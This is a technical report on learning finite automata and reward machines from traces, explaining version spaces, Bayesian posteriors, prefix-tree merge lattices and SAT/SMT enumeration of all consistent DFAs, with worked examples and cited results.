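# Keeping many candidate automata: version spaces and posteriors over the automata that fit observed traces

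## Why a finite set of traces fits several automata

Automaton learning infers a finite-state machine from examples of its behaviour. The learner is given event sequences, each labelled with success or failure or with a record of rewards, and looks for a machine that reproduces those labels. The problem arises in computational linguistics, bioinformatics and speech processing. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the machine describes what has to happen in a task, and in what order, before the reward comes.

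Usually many automata give the observed traces the correct labels and differ only on sequences that nobody has tried yet, so a learner that returns just one of them doesn't show how much is still uncertain.

### Traces, automata and reward machines

A trace is the finite sequence of symbols recorded in one episode, along with its label or rewards if the learner observes them. Each symbol stands for an event that someone chose to record. Suppose the task is to fetch a key and then open a door. A robot that tries the door, finds the key and returns to the door produces the trace *door, key, door*, which is labeled a success. The trace *door, key* is labeled a failure because the robot never returned to the door.

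A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine that reads a trace symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. It has an alphabet of symbols and a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which may be accepting. Its transition function gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA accepts a trace if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state, and the traces it accepts are its language. The key-and-door task needs three states: no key yet, key in hand, and door open. Only the last is accepting. The symbol *door* keeps the DFA in the first state if it is there, and moves it from the second state to the third.

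A reward machine works the same way but outputs numbers instead of a verdict. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to deliver coffee to an office. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office gives a reward of 0. Picking up coffee moves it to a second state, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1. In the paper's general definition, each state supplies a whole reward function, but in the simple version used below, each transition outputs one number. The same step through the office door can therefore earn 0 or 1, depending on what came before, so the agent needs to know the machine's state as well as its own position to predict the reward. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot base rewards on an unbounded count of visits to a room.

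With rewards, a trace is a sequence of observations paired with an equally long sequence of rewards. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, by Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, uses an office where the agent earns 100 for visiting three places in order, loses 50 if it goes to the last place too early, and loses 10 whenever it steps on a fourth place. An agent that makes the three visits in order but steps on the fourth place after the first visit collects 0, −10, 0, 100. Such a trace constrains the reward machine at every step, whereas a single success label constrains a DFA only at the end. This report uses "task automaton" to mean a DFA or reward machine that describes what counts as doing the task.

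### What consistency asks for

An automaton is consistent with a set of traces if it gives each trace its observed label or rewards. For a DFA, Heule and Verwer's *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata* defines this as accepting all the positive traces and none of the negative ones. The definition assumes clean data. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that if rewards are noisy, two traces can have different rewards for the same initial events, and no reward machine fits both.

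If the data are clean, some DFA is always consistent with them. One can build a tree with a state for every prefix of the observed traces (the prefix tree acceptor) and mark its states as the labels require. But this tree only records the data. For any trace not in the data, some consistent DFA accepts it and another rejects it, because any DFA can be modified to change its verdict on that trace alone, though this may require extra states. So a learner that doesn't restrict which automata it considers can't use consistency alone to decide whether to accept an unseen trace.

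The usual restriction is on size. A minimal consistent DFA has the fewest states of any DFA consistent with the examples. Heule and Verwer justify this preference by Occam's razor, arguing that a smaller DFA is a simpler and therefore better explanation of the examples. They describe the goal as a "(non-unique) smallest DFA", since several DFAs of the smallest size can fit the same examples.

### The two-letter example

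A small example shows how much the preference for small automata leaves undecided. The alphabet is {a, b}, and the learner has two traces: the empty trace, which failed, and the trace a, which succeeded.

One state is too few, since it would have to be both accepting and rejecting. With two states, the start state must be rejecting, the other must be accepting, and a must lead from the start state to the accepting state. The data don't determine the other three transitions, which are b from the start state and a and b from the accepting state. Each can lead to either state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 consistent DFAs, all of them minimal.

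| Candidate | b from start leads to | a from accepting leads to | b from accepting leads to | Traces it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | accepting | accepting | those with at least one a |
| 2 | start | accepting | start | those that end in a |
| 3 | start | start | accepting | those with an odd number of a's |
| 4 | start | start | start | those that end in an unbroken run of a's of odd length |
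| 5 | accepting | accepting | accepting | all but the empty trace |
| 6 | accepting | accepting | start | those with an even number of b's after the last a, or with no a and an odd number of b's |
| 7 | accepting | start | accepting | those with an even number of a's after the last b, or with no b and an odd number of a's |
| 8 | accepting | start | start | those of odd length |

No two of these languages are the same. The trace b succeeds exactly if b leads from the start state to the accepting state. The trace aa succeeds exactly if a leads from the accepting state back to itself, and ab succeeds exactly if b leads from the accepting state back to itself. Any two candidates differ in at least one of these transitions, so at least one of the three traces succeeds in one candidate and fails in the other.

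The candidates can describe quite different tasks. Suppose a means that a robot reaches its charging station and b means that it reaches the loading bay. Candidate 1 then requires the robot to visit the charger at some point, while candidate 2 requires it to finish there. A robot that charges and then drives to the loading bay completes the first task but fails the second, and the two observed traces do not favor either task. A learner that returns only candidate 1 will predict success for ab, although four of the eight candidates reject it.

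The size limit makes all eight candidates agree on some unobserved traces, but they can all be wrong. For example, they all accept aaa. If the second a keeps the machine in the accepting state, so does the third, and if the second a sends it back to the start, the third returns it to the accepting state. But if the task is to visit the charger exactly once, aaa should be rejected. An automaton for that task fits both observed traces but needs three states, so the size limit excludes it.

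### Why the smallest automaton need not be the right one

More data makes ties of this kind less common but does not always remove them. In *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016) generated random problems over a two-letter alphabet and searched for every minimal consistent DFA, ignoring copies that differ only in state numbering. For target automata of twelve states, all 100 problems had more than one solution with five strings per state, 52 did with ten, and 8 did with twenty-five.

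These counts understate the ambiguity because the search fixes the target of any transition that no string in the data uses. Such a free transition can lead to any state without affecting consistency, but Ulyantsev and colleagues force it to loop back to its own state to avoid listing every variant. In the two-letter example, all three undecided transitions are free, so the search would keep only candidate 1 and report a unique answer. Free transitions arise easily. In one of their small illustrations, removing one string out of six is enough to create one.

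More data of the same kind may not help if the right automaton is larger than the smallest one that fits. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives an example in which a robot has to build one arrangement of coloured blocks and then a second without passing through a forbidden third. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step from then on, but if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it gets 0.2 at once and nothing afterwards. The true reward machine has four states. The learner saw no rewards, only how an expert's choice of actions depended on what had happened so far. The expert acts at random after either success or failure, because its actions no longer make any difference, so the learner can't tell the two end states apart. The search found more than 1,000 consistent machines with up to four states. When it was limited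 to three, it found only one, apart from renamings of its states, and that machine describes the rewards incorrectly.

The number of solutions can also overstate how much ambiguity remains. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner sees only a robot's positions on a grid of sixteen cells and the expert's choices, and has to work out which cells count as which event. The paper calls the problem "ill-posed", since several reward machines can make the same behaviour optimal. For a pick-up-and-deliver task, histories of up to three steps left more than 150,000 solutions, while histories of up to nine steps left 12, all of them the true machine under different names. In a second task, patrolling four rooms in order, the number of solutions fell from 1,152 at six steps to 36 at nine. Again only the names differed, so the 36 solutions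 amount to a single hypothesis.

Some automata differ by more than the names of their states, but whether the difference matters depends on the environment. Neider and colleagues note that several reward machines can describe the same rewards and differ only on sequences of events that can never occur. If a building has a single key and the robot cannot put it down, it does not matter what a task automaton does on *key, key*. It may matter if the same automaton is used in another building. Their algorithm keeps one minimal machine at a time and infers a new one when a trace contradicts it. This is a real alternative to keeping many machines, provided that the contradicting trace appears before a mistake does serious harm.

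### Version spaces and posteriors

The version space is the set of all hypotheses in a chosen class that are consistent with the data. The idea comes from Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which applied it to rules rather than automata, in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell's method, candidate elimination, keeps a representation of every rule that fits the examples so far and, with each new example, removes the rules that conflict with it. Because it never chooses among the rules that fit, it never has to backtrack. In the two-letter example, with two-state DFAs as the class, the version space is the eight candidates in the table. If the learner now sees ab fail, it removes candidates 1, 3, 5 and 7.

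A version space treats membership as all or nothing. A posterior attaches a probability to each candidate. Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' theorem gives

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D),

where P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the data, and P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels if h is true. Mitchell, in *Bayesian Learning*, works out what this yields under three assumptions: the labels contain no errors, the true hypothesis lies in a finite class H, and no hypothesis is more probable than another at the outset. The prior is then 1/|H| for each hypothesis. The likelihood is 1 if h is consistent and 0 if it is not. P(D) is the share of the class that is consistent, |V|/|H| with V for the version space, and after the division each consistent hypothesis has probability 1/|V| while every other one has probability 0.

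There are 64 two-state DFAs over {a, b} with a fixed start state, since there are 16 choices of transitions and 4 choices of accepting states. Eight of them fit the two traces. A uniform prior gives each DFA probability 1/64, so P(D) is 8/64 and each of the eight candidates has a posterior of 1/8. Many of the 64 recognise the same language, and there are only 26 different languages. Spreading the prior evenly over languages instead still gives each candidate a posterior of 1/8, because the eight candidates all have different languages.

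Mitchell points out that, under these assumptions, every consistent hypothesis is a MAP estimate, that is, a hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. A learner that returns only candidate 1 therefore returns a MAP estimate that is wrong with probability 7/8.

Each assumption can fail. If labels are noisy, a single contradiction should lower a candidate's probability without ruling it out, which is possible with a posterior but not with a plain version space. If the true automaton lies outside the class, the probabilities still add up to one but mean very little. In the exactly-once task, no two-state candidate would remain after the first observation that aaa fails. An even prior is also a choice, and someone who trusts Occam's razor will prefer a prior that favours small automata.

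Eight candidates fit in a table, but there are about 10^23 ways to fill in a ten-state DFA over two letters, so a learner needs a practical way to keep the alternatives. It can hold the whole version space, as a list or in a compact representation. It can sample from the posterior, so that more probable candidates turn up more often. Or it can train a modest number of automata separately and use this ensemble to represent the rest. With any of these methods, it can detect ambiguity by checking whether the candidates disagree about a trace, act in a way that is safe under all or most of them, and pick a next episode whose outcome will rule out many of them.

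## The space of merged prefix trees

A learner can build candidates from the successful traces by recording them in a tree and merging its states. Each merge gives another automaton that accepts the same traces and possibly more. Merging orders these automata from the tree up to a one-state machine that accepts everything. Failed traces rule out the upper part of this order. The remaining automata are consistent with all the traces, but the right one may not be among them.

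### Merging the states of a tree

Adding two more successes to the two-letter example gives three successful traces, a, ab and abb. In the robot version, the robot went to the charger and then to the loading bay zero, one or two times. The prefix tree acceptor then has four states, one each for the empty trace, a, ab and abb, numbered 0 to 3 by how many symbols the machine has read. State 0 leads to 1 on a, 1 leads to 2 on b, and 2 leads to 3 on b. States 1, 2 and 3 are accepting.

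This tree lacks most of its transitions, such as b from state 0. Work on state merging usually allows such gaps and rejects any trace that reaches one. This is equivalent to adding a hidden state that rejects everything, which the state counts below leave out. The convention matters a good deal.

To merge states, the learner partitions them into blocks and turns each block into a single state. Dupont and Miclet (1998), in *Inférence grammaticale régulière*, define the resulting quotient automaton so that a block is accepting if at least one of its members is. One block leads to another on a symbol if some member of the first leads to some member of the second on that symbol. If states 2 and 3 merge, the transition between them becomes a loop, and the machine accepts a followed by any number of b's.

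Merging states can add traces to the language but never remove them. If the tree accepts a trace along some path of states, the quotient can follow the same path block by block and end in an accepting block. The same holds when the learner merges a quotient further.

A set of four states has 15 partitions. The last column of the table shows which of three other traces (the empty trace, aa and b) each quotient accepts.

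| Blocks | Deterministic | Traces it accepts | Accepts among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} {1} {2} {3} | yes | a, ab, abb | none |
| {0,1} {2} {3} | yes | any number of a's, then at most two b's | empty, aa, b |
| {0,2} {1} {3} | yes | ab repeated any number of times, then nothing, a or b | empty, b |
| {0,3} {1} {2} | yes | abb repeated any number of times, then nothing, a or ab | empty |
| {0} {1,2} {3} | no | a, then any number of b's | none |
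| {0} {1,3} {2} | yes | a, then any number of b's | none |
| {0} {1} {2,3} | yes | a, then any number of b's | none |
| {0,1,2} {3} | no | everything | empty, aa, b |
| {0,1,3} {2} | yes | traces where every run of b's before an a has even length | empty, aa, b |
| {0,2,3} {1} | yes | traces without aa | empty, b |
| {0} {1,2,3} | yes | a, then any number of b's | none |
| {0,1} {2,3} | yes | any number of a's, then any number of b's | empty, aa, b |
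| {0,2} {1,3} | yes | traces with no a in an even position | empty, b |
| {0,3} {1,2} | no | the empty trace, and traces that start with a and lack aa | empty |
| {0,1,2,3} | yes | everything | empty, aa, b |

One partition lies above another if further merging turns the second into the first. Any two partitions have a lowest partition above them both and a highest one below them both, which makes the order a lattice. The tree is at the bottom and the one-state automaton at the top. The 15 partitions yield only 11 languages, because four of them describe "a, then any number of b's" and two accept everything.

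### When the true automaton is in the lattice

Searching the lattice is worthwhile only if it contains the automaton behind the data. Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, give a condition under which it does. A set of positive traces is structurally complete for an automaton if, in accepting them, the automaton uses every transition and ends in every accepting state. For DFAs, they prove that if the positive traces are structurally complete for the smallest DFA of the target language, that DFA is a quotient of the prefix tree.

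To prove this, we run every positive trace through the target and put two prefixes in the same block if they reach the same target state. The quotient for this partition has exactly the transitions and accepting states that the traces used, and by assumption the target has no others.

Older definitions of structural completeness left out the condition on accepting states, and Dupont and Miclet show why the theorem fails without it. Suppose the target accepts a and ab, and the only positive trace is ab. This trace uses both transitions but doesn't end after a, so the middle state of its prefix tree is not accepting, and no merge produces the target. If the sample also contains a, the space of merged trees includes the target.

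The condition is also necessary. The positive traces use every transition in every quotient of the tree, so a target with an unused transition cannot be in the lattice. In the two-letter example, four of the eight two-state candidates from the previous section (1, 3, 5 and 7) accept a, ab and abb, but none of them is in the table above. Each has a b transition out of the start state and an a transition out of the accepting state, and no positive trace uses either.

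Suppose the real task is candidate 1, which requires the robot to visit the charger at some point. If the robot also succeeded with baa, that trace would use both missing transitions, the tree would grow from four states to seven, and candidate 1 would be one of its 877 quotients. Until a trace like that is observed, the lattice treats what the robot has never tried as forbidden. This is a strong assumption for a reinforcement learner, since the untried traces may only reflect how it happened to explore.

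### Failed traces and the border set

Merging states never removes a string from the language, so if a quotient accepts a failed trace, every quotient above it in the lattice does too. The learner can discard all of those quotients without checking them. Dupont and colleagues introduced the border set, which consists of the consistent quotients that any further merge would make inconsistent. A partition is consistent exactly if it is in the border set or lies below one of its members.

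| Failed traces | Consistent partitions | Border set |
|---|---|---|
| the empty trace | 5 | {0} {1,2,3} |
| aa | 10 | {0} {1,2,3}; {0,2,3} {1}; {0,2} {1,3}; {0,3} {1,2} |
| aa and b | 7 | {0} {1,2,3}; {0,3} {1,2} |

If the empty trace failed, as it did in the original example, state 0 cannot merge with any of the three accepting states, and the border contains one automaton. If aa is the only failure, states 0 and 1 cannot merge, since merging them would turn the a transition into a loop. That leaves four border automata, each with a different language. One accepts ba and the other three reject it.

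The order compares partitions, so "most merged" need not mean "most permissive". Two of the four border automata for aa show this. The automaton {0} {1,2,3} accepts only traces that consist of a and then b's. None of these traces contains aa, so its language lies inside that of {0,2,3} {1}, although neither partition lies above the other.

In the last row, the second border automaton, {0,3} {1,2}, is nondeterministic. The DFA {0,3} {1} {2} is just below it, and every DFA above {0,3} {1} {2} accepts aa or b. A learner restricted to DFAs therefore has to keep a separate deterministic border containing {0} {1,2,3} and {0,3} {1} {2}. Dupont and Miclet mention in a footnote that the two kinds of border can differ.

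### Merges that force other merges

Merging states 1 and 2 gives a state that leads on b both to itself and to state 3. The machine is now nondeterministic, so a trace may have several paths, and it is accepted if any of them ends in an accepting state. To restore a DFA, the learner must also merge the two targets, which gives {0} {1,2,3}. This is called merging for determinisation, and it can force further merges. If 0 and 3 have already merged, then merging 1 with 2 makes b lead both to {1,2} and to {0,3}, so all four states collapse into one and the machine accepts everything. Merging 1 with 2 looks safe because both are accepting states, but here it fails if the record contains even one failed trace.

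Many learners also put the failed traces into the tree and mark their end states as rejecting. Costa Florêncio and Verwer (2012), in *Regular Inference as Vertex Coloring*, give an example in which bb succeeds and abb fails. The states for b and ab do not conflict directly, because ab has no label. But if they merge, one more b takes both traces to the same state, which would have to both accept and reject. Solver-based methods encode such conflicts and forced merges as constraints.

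Coste and Fredouille (2003), in *Unambiguous Automata Inference by Means of State-Merging Methods*, showed that nondeterministic automata, unlike the partitions that produce them, need not form a lattice, because different partitions can give the same automaton. For example, the prefix tree of the single trace aaaa has states 0 to 4, and the partitions {0,1} {2,3,4} and {0,1,2} {3,4} both produce a start state with a loop and a transition to an accepting state that also has a loop. Coste and Fredouille give two automata that have no highest automaton below them both, and they call the usual talk of a lattice of automata a misuse of terms.

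Each DFA in the search space comes from exactly one partition. The same holds for unambiguous automata, which may be nondeterministic but accept each trace along at most one path. Coste and Fredouille also show that forced merges give the same result in any order. A learner can get from any DFA to any other DFA above it by repeatedly choosing a merge and making the merges it forces. It can therefore reach every DFA in the lattice while visiting only DFAs.

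This seems to conflict with Dupont and Miclet, who call the deterministic part only a semi-lattice. In their example, merging the first and last states of the trace aaa gives a cycle of three states, and any single further merge makes it nondeterministic. But they count each merge as a separate step. If a step also includes the merges needed to restore determinism, the cycle goes straight to the one-state automaton. A companion report, *What is the Search Space for the Inference of Non Deterministic, Unambiguous...*, accordingly concludes that the deterministic and unambiguous spaces are lattices "when using adequate operators".

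Restricting the search to DFAs excludes some languages. Dupont and Miclet give the positive trace baa and a target that accepts any number of blocks, each a b followed by at least one a. A two-state nondeterministic automaton for this target uses all its transitions on baa, but no DFA for the same language does. More positive traces would remove this problem. Including nondeterministic automata makes the search much larger, because it has to start from a machine with a separate branch for every trace. For a, ab and abb, that machine has seven states and so 877 partitions, compared with 15 for the prefix tree. Coste and Fredouille think some nondeterminism is worth allowing, since such automata can be exponentially smaller than DFAs. In their benchmark, the learner for unambiguous automata did better than the one for DFAs.

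### How fast the lattice grows

The number of partitions of n states is the nth Bell number. Dupont and Miclet compute it by adding up S(n, k), the number of partitions with k blocks, which satisfies

S(n, k) = k × S(n − 1, k) + S(n − 1, k − 1).

The last state either joins one of k existing blocks or forms its own. Four states can be partitioned into one, two, three or four blocks in 1, 7, 6 and 1 ways respectively, for a total of 15. The total is 115,975 for ten states and about 5.2 × 10^13 for twenty. Dupont and Miclet give 8.5 × 10^23 for thirty.

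These trees are small, since one successful episode with nineteen events already produces twenty states. A computer that checked a billion partitions per second would need about 14 hours to check every partition of twenty states and about 27 million years for thirty.

A learner need not check every way of merging the prefix tree's states. It can pick a pair of states, merge them in one branch of the search and keep them apart in the other, and drop a branch as soon as a conflict appears. How much searching this avoids depends on which pairs it tries first. Coste and Nicolas (1998), in *Inference of finite automata*, compared several orderings for exploring the set of all minimal consistent DFAs. Three of them pruned the search very well, and an ordering by prefix did best. Most practical learners follow only one path of promising merges and return the DFA where it ends, although Kontos (2025)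 randomises the merges to get a varied set of DFAs.

### Why two boundaries decide so little

Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and most general members of a version space instead of listing them all. *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars* (VanLehn and Ball, 1987) describes how a learner then classifies a new example. The learner classifies it as positive if all the most specific hypotheses accept it, and as negative if none of the most general ones do. Otherwise the example is undecided.

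Without a size limit, consistency with the data does not determine whether any unseen trace should be accepted. The most specific consistent hypothesis is the set of observed successes, which is regular because it is finite, and which every consistent language contains. The most general hypothesis accepts every trace except the observed failures, and it is also regular. The most specific hypothesis therefore rejects every unseen trace, while the most general accepts them all. The two boundaries only restate the data, and each new observation adds one trace to either the list of successes or the list of failures.

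VanLehn and Ball found a related problem with grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that generate strings. They prove that any class of grammars that can describe every finite language contains infinitely many grammars consistent with any finite data. The boundaries become infinite too, because one can keep adding redundant rules to a grammar without changing what it generates. DFAs avoid this redundancy because every regular language has a single smallest DFA, but the two boundary languages still don't determine whether any unseen string belongs to the target language.

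The set of candidates has to be restricted somehow. VanLehn and Ball admit only reduced grammars, in which the removal of any rule would make the grammar inconsistent with the data. With a mild condition on the form of the rules, only finitely many grammars remain. The idea resembles structural completeness, which requires the traces to use every transition, and it has similar drawbacks. A new positive string usually enlarges the space, because there are several ways to extend a grammar so that it generates the string. The two boundaries can therefore coincide before learning is over, so the learner has no test for when to stop. The most specific boundary also remains trivial, and VanLehn and Ball store the positive strings in its place.

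The quotient lattice has the same weaknesses. Adding the single successful trace baa would increase the number of partitions from 15 to 877. The candidates can also never all accept an unseen trace, because the prefix tree itself is always a candidate and accepts only the successful traces already observed.

A limit on the number of states changes this. With the empty trace as the only failure, five partitions are consistent, and a limit of three states removes only the tree. The other four all describe "a, then any number of b's", so they all accept abbb and reject ba. The rejection of ba is doubtful, however, because the same data give a different result for two-state DFAs with no missing transitions. Candidates 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain, and all but candidate 7 accept ba. The two sets of candidates have no language in common, even though the restrictions look similar.

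With a fixed limit on complete DFAs, the version space can only shrink, as in Mitchell's original scheme. If it becomes empty, as it would in the exactly-once task after aaa fails, the learner has to raise the limit, and many traces that had seemed settled become undecided again. Storing only the boundaries also saves little space. Among the original eight candidates, candidate 5 is the most general, while candidates 3, 4, 7 and 8 are most specific, since none of their languages contains another candidate's language. The boundaries therefore contain five of the eight automata, and the learner might as well keep the full list.

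### Asking about missing traces

A teacher who can label any trace makes the lattice more useful. Suppose aa has failed, which leaves ten partitions, and the learner asks about the empty trace. If the positive traces are structurally complete for the target, either answer removes five partitions. If they are not, a success may instead show that state 0, the start state, should be accepting, and all ten partitions survive once it is relabelled. To handle this, Parekh and Honavar (1996), in *An Incremental Interactive Algorithm for Regular Grammar Inference*, drop the assumption of structural completeness at the outset. Their learner eliminates candidates with membership queries they call "safe" and updates the lattice as it goes. Once the traces are structurally complete, the updates stop, every query counts as safe, and the algorithm converges to the target. It depends on a teacher who always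 knows the answer, and a robot without one would have to carry out each trace to learn its label. *A Polynomial Time Incremental Algorithm for Regular Grammar Inference* (Parekh, Nichitiu and Honavar, 1997) also uses labelled examples and membership queries, but it builds a single DFA and extends an earlier query procedure by Dana Angluin.

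## Listing consistent automata with SAT and SMT solvers

Merging the states of a prefix tree never produces an automaton with a transition that no successful trace used. To include automata with such transitions, a learner can fix the number of states and search every complete DFA of that size. SAT solvers are good at this kind of search. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist. If the formula describes a DFA that fits the traces, every solution is a candidate, and the learner can list the candidates by excluding each solution from further search once it is found.

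### Writing the problem as a formula

Most later work builds on an encoding by Heule and Verwer. It starts from the prefix tree of all the traces, including the failures, and maps each node of the tree to one of n states. It has three kinds of variables:

- x(v, i) is true if tree node v maps to state i.
- y(s, i, j) is true if symbol s leads from state i to state j.
- z(i) is true if state i is accepting.

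These clauses tie them together:

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| x(v, 1) or x(v, 2) or … or x(v, n) | every tree node maps to some state |
| if x(v, i) then z(i), where the trace ending at v succeeded | successful traces end in accepting states |
| if x(v, i) then not z(i), where the trace ending at v failed | failed traces end in rejecting states |
| if x(u, i) and x(v, j) then y(s, i, j), where s leads from node u to node v | the DFA has every transition that the traces take |
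| not both y(s, i, j) and y(s, i, k), where j and k differ | a symbol leads from a state to at most one state |

With the transition variables, the number of clauses grows linearly with the number of tree nodes. A more direct encoding would drop these variables and compare nodes in pairs, but its number of clauses would grow quadratically.

In the two-letter example, the tree has one node for the empty trace and one for a. With n = 1, there is no solution because z(1) would have to be both true and false. With n = 2, there are 14 variables, and if the empty trace maps to state 1, the solutions are the eight candidates.

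Heule and Verwer also add clauses that they call redundant, because these clauses do not change whether a solution exists. One of them requires every state to have a transition for every symbol. It still matters when listing solutions, because without it each of the three undecided transitions could also be missing, and the solver would return 27 solutions instead of 8.

To choose the first n to try, Heule and Verwer look for tree nodes that must map to different states. Two nodes conflict if merging them would, directly or through the further merges it forces, merge a success with a failure. If k nodes all conflict with one another, the DFA needs at least k states. In the two-letter example, the empty trace conflicts with the trace "a", so the search can start at n = 2.

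### Ruling out one solution at a time

The full procedure is then as follows.

1. Build the prefix tree, find a large set of nodes that all conflict, and set n to its size.
2. Write the formula for n states and run the solver. If there is no solution, raise n by one and repeat this step.
3. Record the DFA and add a clause that forbids it.
4. Run the solver again, and go back to step 3 until no solution is left.

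The clause in step 3 is a blocking clause. For candidate 1, in which both symbols loop on the accepting state and b loops on the start state, it reads

not y(a, 1, 2) or not y(b, 1, 1) or not y(a, 2, 2) or not y(b, 2, 2).

Any other solution must change at least one of these four transitions. With eight such clauses, the formula has no solution, which proves that the list of consistent two-state automata is complete.

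Ulyantsev and colleagues put only transitions into the blocking clause, reasoning that the transitions fully define the DFA. This is true only if the data determine whether each state is accepting. Suppose the alphabet has one letter, a succeeded, aa and aaa failed, and nobody has observed the empty trace. The smallest DFA has three states, and its start state can be accepting or rejecting. Once the solver finds one version, a clause that forbids its transitions also rules out the other. Adding the z variables to the clause avoids this.

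Their self-loop rule for free transitions also shortens the list, but the learner can recover the omitted automata. In a minimum-size DFA with n states, there are n^f ways to fill in f free transitions, each giving a different language. The single automaton that the rule leaves in the two-letter example has three free transitions, so it represents 2³ = 8 languages. A twelve-state DFA with two free transitions represents 144. A learner that records which transitions are free therefore has a compact representation of the version space for that size.

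### Removing renamed copies

Renumbering a DFA's states doesn't change what it accepts, but each numbering is a separate solution to the formula. If the start state is always number 1, the other n − 1 states can be numbered in (n − 1)! ways. When every state is reachable, these numberings all give different solutions, because a renumbering that preserves the start state and all the transitions must leave every state's number unchanged. A twelve-state DFA would then appear 39,916,800 times. If the formula doesn't fix the start state's number, each DFA appears n! times.

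Heule and Verwer reduce the number of copies by assigning their k conflicting nodes to states 1 to k in advance, which leaves (n − k)! copies of each automaton. This helps a search for one solution, but copies can still make up most of a list of solutions.

Ulyantsev and colleagues remove all the copies by numbering the states in breadth-first order. The start state is 1. The learner then goes through the states in numerical order, follows a before b, and gives each new state the next free number. In the DFA for "visit the charger exactly once", the state after the first a is 2 and the state after the second a is 3. Swapping these two numbers gives the same machine but breaks the breadth-first order.

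The clauses express the order using each state's parent, which is the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. Every state except the start must have a lower-numbered parent, which also excludes unreachable states. Parent numbers may not decrease from one state to the next. If two consecutive states have the same parent, the parent's transition on the symbol *a* must lead to the first of them. For larger alphabets, extra variables put the symbols in alphabetical order.

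The numbering also speeds up the search for a single DFA. On random problems with thirteen states and 650 strings, the search took 196 seconds on average with the numbering, compared with 1,146 for the method that fixes conflicting nodes. But the number of additional clauses grows with the cube of the number of states. *Efficient Symmetry Breaking for SAT-based Minimum DFA Inference* reduces this to the square by using auxiliary variables that compare the parents of consecutive states bit by bit.

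### How long a complete list takes

Ulyantsev and colleagues tested the complete procedure on random problems over two letters, with 100 problems per setting and a limit of one hour each. They compared an incremental solver, which keeps what it has learned when a blocking clause is added, with a restarting solver, which starts over after each solution, and a backtracking search that uses no solver. The table gives mean times in seconds.

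| States | Strings | Incremental | Restarting | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 40 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 95.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 7.8 | 206.1 | most problems unfinished |
| 12 | 60 | 62.9 | 2,051.2 | most problems unfinished |
| 12 | 300 | 26.2 | 29.2 | most problems unfinished |

On the twelve-state problems with 60 strings, the restarting solver repeated its work for each of several solutions. With 300 strings, most problems had only one solution, so restarting added little time. An incremental solver helps more when the data are more ambiguous. All these times are for lists shortened by the self-loop rule.

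The same encoding can allow for wrong labels. For each labelled tree node, Ulyantsev and colleagues add a variable that switches off the node's label clause, and they let at most K of these variables be true. The space of candidates grows quickly. With K = 1, the two-letter example has one-state solutions, because accepting everything misclassifies only the empty trace and rejecting everything misclassifies only the trace `a`. The search also becomes much harder. With 350 strings, of which 1 percent could be mislabelled, proving that no seven-state DFA fitted took 995 seconds on average. At 2 percent, most runs exceeded the 30-minute limit.

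### SMT encodings

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts formulas that contain integers and functions as well as true-or-false variables. This makes the encoding shorter. Smetsers, Fiterău-Broştean and Vaandrager (2018), in *Model Learning as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem*, use a function *map* from tree nodes to states, a transition function δ and a function λ that gives each state's label. Three constraints tie the DFA to the traces:

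- *map*(empty trace) = start state
- δ(*map*(w), s) = *map*(ws) for every prefix w followed by symbol s in the tree
- λ(*map*(w)) = the observed label of w, for every labelled trace w

A fourth constraint restricts the values of δ to the n states. Since δ is a function, each transition has only one target, and no clause is needed to forbid a second. Blocking a solution works as before, by adding a constraint that at least one value of δ or λ must change.

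The main advantage is flexibility. Smetsers and colleagues also encode Mealy machines, which output a symbol at each transition just as a simple reward machine outputs a number, and register automata, which can store data values and compare them later. They report developing learners for register automata, including one for systems that cannot be reset, in only a few weeks. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) still uses this kind of encoding with the solver Z3 to decide whether a complete DFA with at most n states exists.

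The evidence on speed is mixed. *Exact Searching for the Smallest Deterministic Automaton* (Wieczorek, Strąk and colleagues, 2021) compares a new SMT encoding with that of Smetsers and colleagues and with a SAT encoding that uses breadth-first numbering. On 70 sets of words from random regular expressions, the mean times were 187 seconds for the new encoding, 378 for that of Smetsers and colleagues, and 752 for the SAT encoding, with each run that exceeded the limit counted as an hour. The difference between the two SMT encodings was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.07). The SAT encoding exceeded the limit only with alphabets of five or more letters, and it was faster than the new SMT encoding on eight of the ten sets with two-letter alphabets. Every run stopped at the first DFA, so these results don't show which method lists all solutions faster.

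### Smaller formulas

The formula grows with the prefix tree, but many of the tree's nodes are interchangeable. If aaa and aab both succeeded and no observed trace extends either, one node can represent both endings. *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) merges all such nodes before calling the solver. Two nodes merge if they have the same status and, for each symbol, either both have a transition to the same node or neither has a transition. The result is a three-valued DFA, whose states are accepting, rejecting or "don't care". It preserves the observed labels and leaves all other traces unlabelled, so the set of consistent DFAs stays the same. Merging prefix-tree states in the lattice, by contrast, generalises beyond the data.

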